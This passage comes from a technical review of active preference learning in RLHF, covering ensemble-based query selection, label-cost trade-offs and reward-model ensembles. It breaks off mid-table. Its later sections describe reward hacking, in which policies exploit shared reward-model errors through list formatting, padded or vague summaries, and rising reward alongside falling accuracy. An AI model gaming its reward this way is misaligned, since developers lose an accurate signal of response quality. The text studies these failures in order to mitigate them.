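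A correlation of 0.36 is weak but still useful, and more so when there are more candidate pairs to choose from. If disagreement and error are both normally distributed, the pair with the most disagreement out of 16 will have an error that is on average 0.64 standard deviations above the mean. The figure would be 0.93 with 120 candidate pairs, the number in the Google experiment, and about 1.3 with the 4,950 pairs that 100 responses can form. These last two figures are too high, since pairs that share a response aren't independent. Even so, an ensemble that gains little from choosing among 16 recorded comparisons could gain more from choosing among a large set of new ones.

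There was also little room for the rules to differ in accuracy. Even a reward model of the same size trained on the full set of about 93,000 comparisons agreed with people only 62% of the time, plus or minus three points, compared with 50% for random guessing. With 4,096 labels, a rule that needed fewer labels to learn the same amount would have been only slightly more accurate than the others.

The version of Thompson sampling in this experiment also differs from the one that chooses responses for a rater. It ranked 16 comparisons, mostly about different Reddit posts, by one ensemble member's scores. But preference labels don't determine how rewards for one post compare with rewards for another, so these scores include arbitrary constants and the choice may have been close to random. The variance rule avoided this problem by comparing predicted preferences. Gleave and Irving's result therefore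 provides fair evidence against infomax on a small set of recorded comparisons, but very little evidence about Thompson sampling.

### Random pairs from modern models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* covers newer models and fresh responses. It trained four language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The raters ranged from DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model, to GPT-5. One group of models learned from random pairs of the policy's own responses, and another from pairs chosen by a rule based on active preference learning (APL).

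The rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that the policy gives its own samples low probability on average. It then takes the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the policy. On the harmlessness prompts, the average win rates over three runs were as follows, with random pairs first and pairs chosen by the rule second.

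| Rater | Llama 3B | Qwen 1.7B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver, trained for safety | 86.3 / 87.5 | 60.2 / 60.5 | 54.9 / 75.9 |
| DeBERTa | 73.7 / 96.5 | 97.9 / 96.7 | 78.9 / 97.4 |
| Skywork | 77.1 / 72.7 | 60.9 / 61.5 | 73.6 / 72.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5 / 78.5 | 85.1 / 66.4 | 68.5 / 65.1 |

Each method has the higher average in six of the twelve cases. With GPT-5-mini as the rater, random pairs did better for all three models, by almost 19 points for Qwen.

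The three large gains for chosen pairs come from cases where some of the random runs went badly wrong. With random pairs, Gemma's accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 10 points with Beaver and 12 with DeBERTa. With chosen pairs, it changed by less than half a point. The paper concludes that selection can stabilise fragile models, and that the effect is much smaller for Llama and Qwen. But Llama with DeBERTa shows the same pattern, losing 11.5 points with random pairs and 0.9 with chosen pairs. Its random runs had an average win rate of 73.7% and a standard deviation of 38.7 points, which is what two runs at 96% and one at 29% would give. The evidence for a stabilising effect may therefore depend on one bad run in each case.

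The rule was also slower, taking 181 seconds on one GPU for each cycle of collecting labels and updating the policy, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. That is a good reason not to use it when a reward model supplies the labels for free, but it matters less with human raters. If a GPU costs $4 an hour, the extra time costs about 19 cents per cycle, while Lambert puts a single human judgement at a dollar or more.

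### Do these results count against Thompson sampling?

The APL-style rule has no ensemble and so no measure of epistemic uncertainty. High entropy means a prompt allows many different wordings, so a request for a poem has high entropy even if the reward model predicts exactly which poems people like. The second step favors pairs for which the policy already predicts a clear winner. In the earlier example with four responses and three ensemble members, a rule based on the average difference in reward would compare A with D. The ensemble members disagreed less about that pair than about four of the other five. Such pairs can still help DPO, which learns more from wide gaps in quality, but their labels seldom correct a reward model.

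Setting the experiments side by side shows how little they overlap.

| Experiment | Source of uncertainty | Choices for each query | Baseline | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Ensemble of whole reward models | 16 recorded comparisons | Random comparison | Accuracy in predicting people's choices | No gain |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | None; entropy and reward gap | Pairs of fresh responses | Random pair of fresh responses | Final win rate and benchmark accuracy | No consistent gain |
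| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Ten heads | 100 fresh responses | Two ordinary samples | Win rate of the best of 100 | Large saving |
| Liu and colleagues | Twenty heads | 20 fresh responses | Two ordinary samples | Win rate of the policy | Two to five times fewer labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | 100 heads | 16 fresh responses | Random pair from 16 | Win rate of the policy | Better than random pairs |

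Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too alike, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the members of all three successful ensembles had even more in common.

The newer negative study may have missed gains because its main results are win rates at the end of training. If both methods had levelled off by then, one that reached that level with half the labels would look no better. The experiments with positive results instead counted how many labels each method needed to reach the same win rate.

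*Random Is Hard to Beat* offers another explanation, which would also apply to Thompson sampling. Modern language models learn so much in pretraining that almost any pair of their own responses may be useful to train on, leaving little for a selection rule to add. But in the Google experiment, infomax beat random pairs from the same sixteen responses, even though the policy had nine billion parameters, more than any of these four models. Strong pretraining alone therefore doesn't make selection pointless, at least with that experiment's simulated rater.

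Liu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison, testing APL and their own ensemble method with the same policies, DPO loss and rater. Only the ensemble method clearly beat passive training at the largest model size. This suggests that the failure of APL-style selection has more to do with its rule than with active exploration in general. The comparison is imperfect because the ensemble also produced extra labels for training the policy, and Liu and colleagues tested the effect of those labels separately only at one billion parameters.

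## How should a limited labelling budget be spent?

Choosing queries takes computation. For example, the APL-style rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* made each training cycle take twenty times as long. Whether a developer should accept the extra computation depends mainly on the price of a label.

Suppose a developer trains on $M$ prompts and buys $L$ labels at a price of $p$ each. An exploring system also writes $N$ candidates per prompt, scores them with every ensemble member and updates the ensemble. Leaving out the training of the policy, which every method has to pay for, the run costs

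$$C = Lp + M\big[Ng + N(e + kh) + u\big]$$

Here $g$ is the cost of writing one response, $e$ is the cost of running the reward model's shared language model on it, and $h$ is the cost of one head. The ensemble has $k$ members, and updating it costs $u$ per prompt. Passive online DPO writes two responses per prompt and needs no reward model. If both methods use the same prompts and produce equally good policies, exploration pays for itself when

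$$p\,(L_{\text{passive}} - L_{\text{active}}) > M\big[(N-2)g + N(e+kh) + u\big]$$

The break-even saving in labels is therefore the cost of the extra computing divided by the price of a label.

### A worked example

The appendix of *AERO* reports GPU-hours for a Llama model with one billion parameters. Each run used 64,000 prompts, in 500 rounds of 128. Online DPO took about 22 GPU-hours per run, and AERO, with 20 candidates per prompt and 20 heads, took about 53. At $4 per GPU-hour, the extra 31 hours would cost about $124.

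Label prices vary much more. Lambert puts the upper end for a human judgement above $10 per prompt. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers make 1,530 comparisons and give 1,539 scores against lists of criteria, and valued their time at about $48,500. Comparing took less than half as long as scoring, so the average comparison cost roughly $10 or less. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate $1.30 for a crowdworker's label. They paid about one cent per pair for an AI judge that voted 32 times on each. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports the lowest human price, at $0.10 to $0.70 per annotation.

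| Source of the label | Price | Labels exploration must save | Share of 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | $10 | 13 | 0.02% |
| Crowdworker | $1.30 | 96 | 0.15% |
| Cheapest human label | $0.10 | 1,240 | 2% |
| AI judge, 32 votes | $0.01 | 12,400 | 19% |

AERO used 27,300 labels and online DPO used 64,000. With experts, using 36,700 fewer labels would save $367,000. With the AI judge, it would save $367, or $243 after paying for the extra computing. If the AI judge voted only once per pair, a label would cost about 0.03 cents, and exploration would have to save about 400,000 labels to cover the extra computing, several times as many as the whole run uses.

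A larger policy also raises the number of labels that exploration must save to break even. If the extra computing cost a hundred times as much, exploration would have to save 1,240 expert labels, still only 2% of the total, or 1.24 million one-cent AI labels. The case for exploration is therefore very strong when experts do the labelling but weak when cheap AI judges do.

The calculation leaves out two things that favour exploration. First, exploration may produce a better policy. After about 12 GPU-hours per run, AERO had a higher win rate than online DPO with the same compute, so exploration might have been worthwhile there even with free labels. (The reward model that supplied the labels was also used to judge the win rate.) Second, fewer labels take less time to collect. *Skywork-Reward-V2* collected 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. At that rate, 64,000 labels would take 21 to 32 weeks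 and 27,300 would take 9 to 14, so an extra 16 hours of computing hardly matters.

### Why heads cost so little

These figures depend on the ensemble members sharing one language model. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a model with 0.4 billion parameters needs about 400 billion operations to process a 500-token response. A head with 270,000 weights runs only once per response and needs about half a million operations. Twenty heads therefore add about 0.003% to the computation.

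With separate reward models, the scoring term changes from $N(e+kh)$ to $Nk(e+h)$. Twenty members and 20 candidates require 400 runs of a full language model per prompt, compared with 20 for an ensemble of heads. The gap in computation is similar for updates. If the shared model is frozen, the system can store its output for each labelled response and train only the heads. Each separate model needs a training step through its whole network, which takes about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass on the same text.

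### Human labels or AI labels?

A developer can also save money by buying cheaper labels. Banerjee and colleagues compared AI-made and human preference data at equal cost by training three models of seven to eight billion parameters and having another language model judge the results. For general helpfulness, most of the improvement from AI-made data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which gains levelled off. The best human dataset caught up only at $13,000, where it passed the AI-made data for two of the three models, while for summaries, human data never caught up.

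This is weaker evidence for AI labels than it looks, because Banerjee and colleagues also trained the models to imitate the preferred responses. The datasets contained different responses, so the comparison partly reflects which responses were better written. They also bought labels without active selection. If exploration could make each human label as useful as ten randomly chosen ones, the $13,000 point would fall to about $1,300, though nobody has shown such a saving with human labellers.

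Mixing human and AI labels at random did not help in their tests. *RLTHF* (2025) did better by choosing which comparisons people should label. When people labelled 6% of a dataset and an AI model labelled the rest, a reward model predicted preferences with 89.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the AI model. If an expert label costs $10 and an AI label costs one cent, that mixture costs about 61 cents per comparison.

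### Which prompts deserve a label?

Most of the exploration rules described so far choose two responses but send every prompt to the rater. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) also chooses the prompt, requesting a label for the prompt and response pair with the greatest last-layer uncertainty, $\Delta\phi^\top \Sigma\, \Delta\phi$.

They also prove that picking prompts at random can fail. In their example, the reward depends on two features. In every prompt but one, the two responses differ only in the first feature. In the remaining prompt, the better response is worse on the first feature but makes up for it on the second. A learner that never gets a label for that prompt attributes the reward entirely to the first feature and picks the wrong response there. With 10,000 prompts and 1,000 randomly placed labels, this happens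 at least 80% of the time.

Das and colleagues judge a policy by its worst prompt, which makes random choice look worse than it does on average. The mistake lowers the reward by 9.2 units on the one unusual prompt, but by only 0.0009 when averaged over all 10,000. Their rule guarantees that the worst-case gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ labels. This guarantee would matter much more to a developer worried about rare but serious failures than to one who wants better answers on average.

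In an experiment with film reviews, a reward model trained on 5% of the comparisons, chosen by uncertainty, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. In a second test, on requests for help, the policy trained on selected prompts beat the one trained on random prompts 60% of the time. However, the researchers had raised the share of pairs whose rewards differed by less than 1 from about 43% in the original data to 56% in that training pool, and they expected random selection to do badly on such a pool.

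Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, let the policy skip the rater when it already predicts a clear winner. Their method, ADPO, calculates the reward gap implied by the policy. If the gap is below 1.5, which means a predicted preference between 18% and 82%, it asks for a label. Otherwise the policy trains on its own prediction. (The printed formula has the inequality the wrong way round, but the text and the query counts agree on this version.)

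ADPO used 32,000 labels and averaged 59.01 on six benchmarks, while DPO used 62,000 and averaged 58.66. ADPO's whole advantage came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On the other five benchmarks, DPO averaged 62.0 and ADPO 61.7. DPO had already reached 58.60 after 35,700 labels, so the rest added little. When Ji and colleagues dropped the labels the model made itself, ADPO's average fell to about 58.5, even with more labels from the rater.

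Because ADPO relies on one model's predictions, it will also keep asking about ties, however many labels it already has on similar pairs.

### Putting it to a vote

AERO, published in November 2026, sends the preference oracle the prompts on which its ensemble members disagree, whereas SEA sends a fixed share of prompts chosen at random. AERO keeps most of SEA's design, including the 20 candidates per prompt and the 20 heads on a frozen language model.

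Each member votes for the candidate it scores highest. If $\hat p_j$ is the share of votes for candidate $j$, the vote entropy is

$$\mathrm{VE}(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat p_j \ln \hat p_j$$

where candidates without votes add nothing. For an ensemble of ten, a 5–5 vote gives $-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.5 \ln 0.5) = \ln 2$, or about 0.69.

| Votes of ten members | Vote entropy |
|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.33 |
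| 5–5 | 0.69 |
| Ten different favourites | 2.30 |

AERO then sets the threshold for high disagreement with Otsu's method, which was designed to separate dark from light areas in images. In each round, it sorts the prompts by vote entropy and tries every possible cut between a low group and a high group. It keeps the cut with the largest value of $w_0 w_1 (u_0 - u_1)^2$, where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the two groups' shares of the prompts and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their average entropies. For example, if six prompts have entropies of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, the cut falls between 0.2 and 0.7.

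For prompts above the cut, AERO picks a pair by SEA's mixed rule and sends it to the oracle for labelling. For the rest, it picks the pair with the clearest predicted winner and labels it with the ensemble's average prediction. As in SEA, both kinds of label train the policy, but only the oracle's labels train the ensemble. Because the heads are untrained at the start, every prompt goes to the oracle in the first eight rounds.

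A vote records which candidate each ensemble member scores highest, but not by how much. Suppose five of ten members score A above B by 0.01 and the other five score B above A by 0.01. The vote is 5–5, yet all ten members predict that a rater would be almost indifferent. Selecting prompts by vote entropy can therefore send the oracle a prompt on which the members barely disagree.

### How many labels did voting save?

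*AERO* evaluates the methods on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a model answers 805 instructions and GPT-4 Turbo compares its answers with fixed reference answers. The win rates below are corrected for GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long answers. Standard errors, where the paper gives them, come from three runs.

| Policy | Method | Labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Online DPO | 64,000 | 8.8% |
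| | SEA | 45,300 | 11.5% ± 0.5 |
| | AERO | 27,300 | 11.7% ± 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Online DPO | 64,000 | 12.9% |
| | SEA | 45,300 | 14.2% ± 0.2 |
| | AERO | 31,500 | 15.3% ± 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Online DPO | 38,400 | 40.5% |
| | SEA | 27,300 | 44.4% |
| | AERO | 18,300 | 44.4% |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA, and their scores on the smaller Llama model are too close to tell apart. Online DPO needed fewer than the 64,000 labels it used, because its score on that model was higher, at 10.2%, after 38,400 labels. The paper ran Arena-Hard, another outside test, only on the eight-billion-parameter model. AERO scored 17.2%, online DPO 17.7% and the untrained starting model 17.0%, so the gains on AlpacaEval may not extend to harder prompts.

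The most useful experiment is a control that sent the same share of prompts to the oracle but picked them at random. Everything else stayed the same, including the ensemble, the label budget and the way AERO chose pairs. Voting gave a higher average win rate than random selection at every number of labels, and did better over the whole range in all three pairs of runs. Three pairs is a small sample, but because only the choice of prompts differed, this is some of the cleanest evidence that an ensemble's disagreement shows where labels are useful.

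Another test suggests that AERO may use more labels than it needs. One run sent a fixed 15% of prompts to the oracle, again those with the highest vote entropy, and reached a win rate of 66.2% with 10,400 labels. A run with a 65% share used nearly four times as many labels (39,800) but reached only 66.8%, while AERO reached 63.8% to 64.6% with about 27,000. However, each fixed share had only one run, and the win rates come from the reward model that supplied the labels.

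Otsu's method ignores the price of a label. It finds a natural break in the disagreement scores, so it selects the same number of labels whether each costs one cent or $10. A developer paying experts should probably start by labelling a small fixed share of the data and raise that share only if the policy stops improving.

AERO and SEA use nearly the same amount of compute, about 53 and 57 GPU-hours per run. Counting votes reuses scores that both systems need anyway.

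### Should ambiguous comparisons be thrown away?

AERO also filters out comparisons that it expects to be close. For each pair, it computes the entropy of every member's predicted preference and takes the average:

$$A(x,y,y') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z=1}^{k} \Big[-p_z \ln p_z - (1-p_z)\ln(1-p_z)\Big]$$

Here $p_z$ is the probability that member $z$ assigns to the first response being preferred. The average entropy is highest, at 0.69, when every member predicts 50%, and AERO excludes pairs above 0.6. If all members agree, this excludes pairs with predictions between 29% and 71%. If half the members predict 95% and the other half 5%, the uncertainty is epistemic and the average entropy is only 0.20, so AERO keeps the pair.

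ADPO does nearly the opposite, sending only near-even comparisons to the rater. Labels on these comparisons can improve a reward model a lot, but they largely cancel out when used to train a policy directly. A developer could use them to train only the reward model, an option that *AERO* doesn't test.

The filter had little effect in the experiments. It removed about 5.5% of the training pairs, and the version without it had almost the same learning curve. This is weak evidence about how the filter would perform with noisy raters, because the oracle was a reward model that always preferred the response it scored higher, so no comparison was ambiguous. When all the heads predicted 50%, they couldn't predict which response the oracle would prefer. The filter was also most active just after the first eight rounds, when the heads had been trained on few labels, which suggests that it was partly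 removing comparisons the ensemble had yet to learn about.

The filter could remove far more pairs when people do the labelling. Two members of Banerjee and colleagues' team agreed on 80% of 50 comparisons about helpfulness and 60% of 50 comparisons of summaries. If all pairs were equally hard, 60% agreement would mean that the favoured response wins about 72% of the time, which is right at the filter's threshold. AERO drops a prompt only when no pair passes, so it would often replace a rejected pair with a more lopsided one. Lopsided pairs should also become harder to find as the policy improves and its responses become more alike.

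A prediction of 50% can also have two different causes. Raters may not care which response they get, so dropping the pair loses little, or half may strongly prefer a blunt answer and the other half a gentle one. The filter would drop both kinds of pair, so the training data would lose the questions that divide people most. The policy's behaviour on those questions would then depend on what it had learned from less divisive ones. Keeping the labels wouldn't fully solve this, because a single reward function can only represent the split as a tie.

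A better labelling form could at least distinguish raters who are indifferent from raters who disagree with each other. Lambert describes scales that run from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, sometimes with a tie in the middle. On a scale with a tie, indifferent raters would choose the middle and divided raters would choose opposite ends. Developers usually reduce these answers to a binary choice before training the reward model, which discards the difference. Detecting a split also requires several people to label the same pair, and at $10 a label, five labels for each of 1,000 pairs would cost $50,000.

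## Does exploration reduce reward hacking or make it worse?

Saving labels is only worthwhile if the resulting policy is good, and reward hacking (also called overoptimisation) can raise a policy's reward-model score without improving its responses. An exploring learner looks for responses that might be better than its best estimate suggests, but the reward model will have overrated some of them. A rater who sees an overrated response can correct its score, but if the policy trains on the score without that check, it learns to exploit the error.

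### One ensemble, two opposite uses

Exploration treats an ensemble's disagreement about a response as a reason to try it. Thompson sampling randomly samples one member of the ensemble and picks the response that member scores highest, even if every other member gives it a low score. Exploration bonuses deliberately overestimate uncertain rewards, as *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* points out.

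Cautious training treats the same disagreement as a reason to stay away. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores of $k$ members into one reward for the policy:

| Rule | Reward | If one of five members overrates a response by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar r$ | The reward rises by 1 |
| Minimum | $\min_j r_j$ | The reward doesn't rise if the other four are right |
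| Mean minus penalty | $\bar r - \lambda \cdot \text{variance}$ | The reward falls by 1 when $\lambda = 0.5$ |

The penalty works best against large errors. If the same member overrated the response by only 1, the reward would still rise by 0.12. The minimum and the penalty also require all members' scores to share a zero point for each prompt. The mean works without one because the members' arbitrary constants shift it by the same amount for every response to that prompt.

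Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive optimism and caution from nearly the same formula. If $r$ is a draw from the posterior and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, the two effective rewards are

$$\tilde r_{\text{optimistic}} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big], \qquad \tilde r_{\text{cautious}} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

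The optimistic version averages $e^{r/\beta}$ over the posterior, where $e^{r/\beta}$ is the factor by which the best policy favours a response. The cautious version assumes an adversary who can make low rewards more likely but is penalised for departing from the posterior. If the posterior is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the optimistic formula reduces to $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$ and the cautious one to $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$.

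In an earlier example, one response had a mean reward of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and another had a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the second response's greater uncertainty puts it ahead under optimism, 1.16 to 1.04, and far behind under caution, 0.44 to 0.96.

The three rules that Coste and colleagues tested are special cases or approximations of the cautious formula. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. Suppose eight of ten members score a response at 2 and the other two score it at 0, so that the mean is 1.6:

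| $\beta$ | Optimistic | Cautious | Mean minus variance$/2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.63 | 1.57 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.16 | −1.96 |

In the last row, the normal approximation gives a reward far below any ensemble member's score. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still recommend the approximation as a default, because small ensembles give poor estimates of anything beyond the variance. That advice is risky at the $\beta$ values of 0.01 to 0.02 that worked best for InstructGPT. They also say that the adversary's $\beta$ need not equal the policy's, so a developer could combine a weak KL penalty with moderate caution.

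### How well does caution work?

Coste and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and smaller reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters learned from those labels. Each ensemble had five of these smaller models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In one version of the experiment, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels because human raters disagree roughly a quarter of the time.

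In the best-of-N tests, the 44-million-parameter reward models chose among as many as 12,500 responses per prompt. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still allowed hacking, so the gold score eventually fell as the number of responses grew. Taking the minimum score or penalizing variance prevented this decline.

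Reward hacking was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which limited how much the policy improved.

Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement among the ensemble's reward models during training with noisy labels. Disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the models' mean score, but only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. Training on the mean therefore moved the policy towards responses whose scores the models disagreed about, which are the responses an exploration rule would send to a rater.

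Flipping labels at random makes the problem easier in one respect, because the reward models don't learn a consistent bias from random errors. If every rater preferred long answers, all five models in the ensemble would learn that preference.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, tested whether it matters how the reward models in an ensemble come to differ. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data the 25 were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

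They then built ensembles of five whose members differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. For summaries of Reddit posts, using the largest reward models to pick the best of several responses gave these win rates against the starting policy:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

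More than half of the ensemble's benefit came from varying the pretraining, which is the part that takes the most compute. The exploration experiments do not vary pretraining, and the heads in their ensembles are probably even more alike than the members that differed only in fine-tuning.

The aggregation rule mattered much less. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse, so these results support cautious rules less than those of Coste and colleagues do. One likely reason is that caution only helps with errors on which the ensemble members disagree.

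Newer work has mostly looked for ways of being cautious that need less compute or are more selective. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives unreliable rewards less weight when training the policy and reports less hacking on three preference datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) presents its method as an alternative to using uncertainty to guide exploration. It reports 93.6% fewer hacking incidents, but this result comes from GridWorld, where an agent moves around a small grid, so it is weak evidence about language models.

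*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trains a reward model with several specialised sub-networks and then merges them into one, so scoring takes no more compute than with an ordinary reward model. On a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the merged versions generally led to higher gold scores than combining four separate reward models by mean, minimum or a penalty. The gold scores still fell somewhat after their peak. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could have missed errors that they all shared.

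### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found several hacks that even their most diverse ensembles didn't stop. When they trained a policy to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Training for factual accuracy instead made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers, since a vague summary contains little that could be wrong.

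In each case, every ensemble member scored the change as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved so far from the labelled responses that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. They warn that epistemic neural networks may have this problem too.

Using reward models from different developers in an ensemble doesn't necessarily prevent reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model according to the average judgement of four language models from different families, one of which was the model being trained. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first and then fell while the average reward kept rising.

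Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why adding members brings so little. Suppose each of $J$ members makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$. The error of their mean then has variance $\sigma^2/J_{\text{eff}}$, where

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

This effective size is the number of independent members that would do as well.

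| Correlation $\rho$ | 10 members count as | 100 members count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The ensemble's effective size can never exceed $1/\rho$. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same limit for the accuracy of a combined judgement. If each member picks the better of two responses 84% of the time, ten independent members would be right 99.9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between members, ten members would be right 91% of the time, and adding more could not raise that above 92%.

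Real reward models seem to be in this range. In one test by Afrin and Shihab, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for a hundred heads on one language model, the design that Asghari and colleagues used. Even if it were only 0.5, their ensemble would average away errors about as well as two independent reward models.

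A larger ensemble can still be useful for exploration, because a shared error and a disagreement are separate quantities. Write each member's error as a shared part $c$ plus an individual part $u_j$, all independent. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_j)$$

The shared part doesn't appear in the second formula, so an ensemble's scores for a response can be close together even when they are all much too high. The scores can also vary widely around a correct mean.

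Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error shared by every member of the ensemble. Suppose all ten members score a response at 3. Its true value may be 3, or it may be 0 with every member overrating it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so the disagreement, minimum and variance penalty are too. Only outside evidence, such as a rater's label, can distinguish the two cases.

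### Why searching more candidates finds larger errors

A shared error does more damage when there are more candidates to choose from, because picking the highest score favours responses with large positive errors. Suppose the error of the ensemble's mean has variance $v$ and that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. The chance that one candidate's error exceeds $t$ is then at most $e^{-t^2/2v}$, and the chance that any of $K$ candidates does so is at most

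$$K e^{-t^2/2v}$$

This bound stays above 1 until $t$ reaches $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ and then falls quickly, so the largest error is usually around that size or smaller. The square root appears because the logarithm of the bound falls with the square of $t$. Afrin and Shihab prove that the selected response's score exceeds its true quality, on average, by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ plus any constant error shared by every response to the prompt. Squaring the number of candidates, for example from 16 to 256, raises the square-root term by only 41%.

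The next table gives the bound without the constant, in units of one member's standard error.

| Candidates | One reward model | Ten members, $\rho = 0.5$ | Ten independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 12,500 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The actual overstatement is usually smaller than the bound, because the highest-scoring response is often good as well as overrated. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound.

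Adding candidates doesn't have to make the selected response worse, either. If true quality and error are independent and normal, with variances of 1 and 0.55, going from 16 to 100 candidates raises the expected overstatement of the selected response's quality from 0.78 to 1.11, but it also raises the expected quality from 1.42 to 2.01. Coste and colleagues saw true quality fall, so real errors must do more harm than this model predicts. They may grow as responses become less like the labelled ones. The theorem also covers candidates from a fixed source. Afrin and Shihab say it can fail when the policy trains along with its evaluators.

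They also tested five reward models on mathematics problems, using them to choose among 32 answers per problem from a small language model. About 37% of the test problems had a correct answer among the 32. Choosing by the five models' average score was correct on 10.0% of the problems, about three percentage points better than using a single reward model. The two more cautious methods, taking the minimum score and penalizing uncertainty, were each correct on 10.8%, but their difference from averaging was well within the margin of error.

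### Can a rater's label correct an overrated response?

A rater provides the outside evidence that the ensemble lacks. Surprising labels also change a reward model the most. If the model scores a flawed response 3 units above a plain one and the rater picks the plain one, the gradient is about twenty times as large as if the rater had agreed.

Exploration and caution could therefore work together. Responses with uncertain rewards would go to raters for exploration, and the policy would avoid those responses until the labels arrive.

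Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found that a reward model was less accurate on responses containing tokens that its training data did not support. They paired each response with one from the initial model and checked whether the reward model ranked the two the same way as a gold model. The rankings matched for 75.9% of pairs when every token in the response was supported, but for only 58.1%, not far above chance, when at least one was not. Their method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value, so that the policy stays where the reward model is reliable. Exploration can instead make the reward model reliable on more kinds of responses by collecting labels for those it currently judges poorly.

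The best evidence that new labels reduce hacking comes from *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). The study ran four rounds of collecting labels, training a reward model and training a policy. Each round used 1,000 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a simulated test bed, and a seven-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. In the first round, the policy's gold score dropped below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth round the score stayed positive at the same distance.

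Training on the labels from all rounds worked best. Part of that gain could come from having more data. But reward models that trained only on the newest 1,000 labels also prevented the collapse, so it seems to matter that the labels cover what the current policy writes. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some hacking remained after four. Wolf and colleagues chose the pairs passively, so their experiment supports the idea that labels can correct reward hacking but doesn't test whether active exploration speeds this up.

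### Which exploration rules expose a shared error?

An exploration rule can only help correct an overrated response if it shows that response to a rater. Suppose three members all overrate a flawed response F:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
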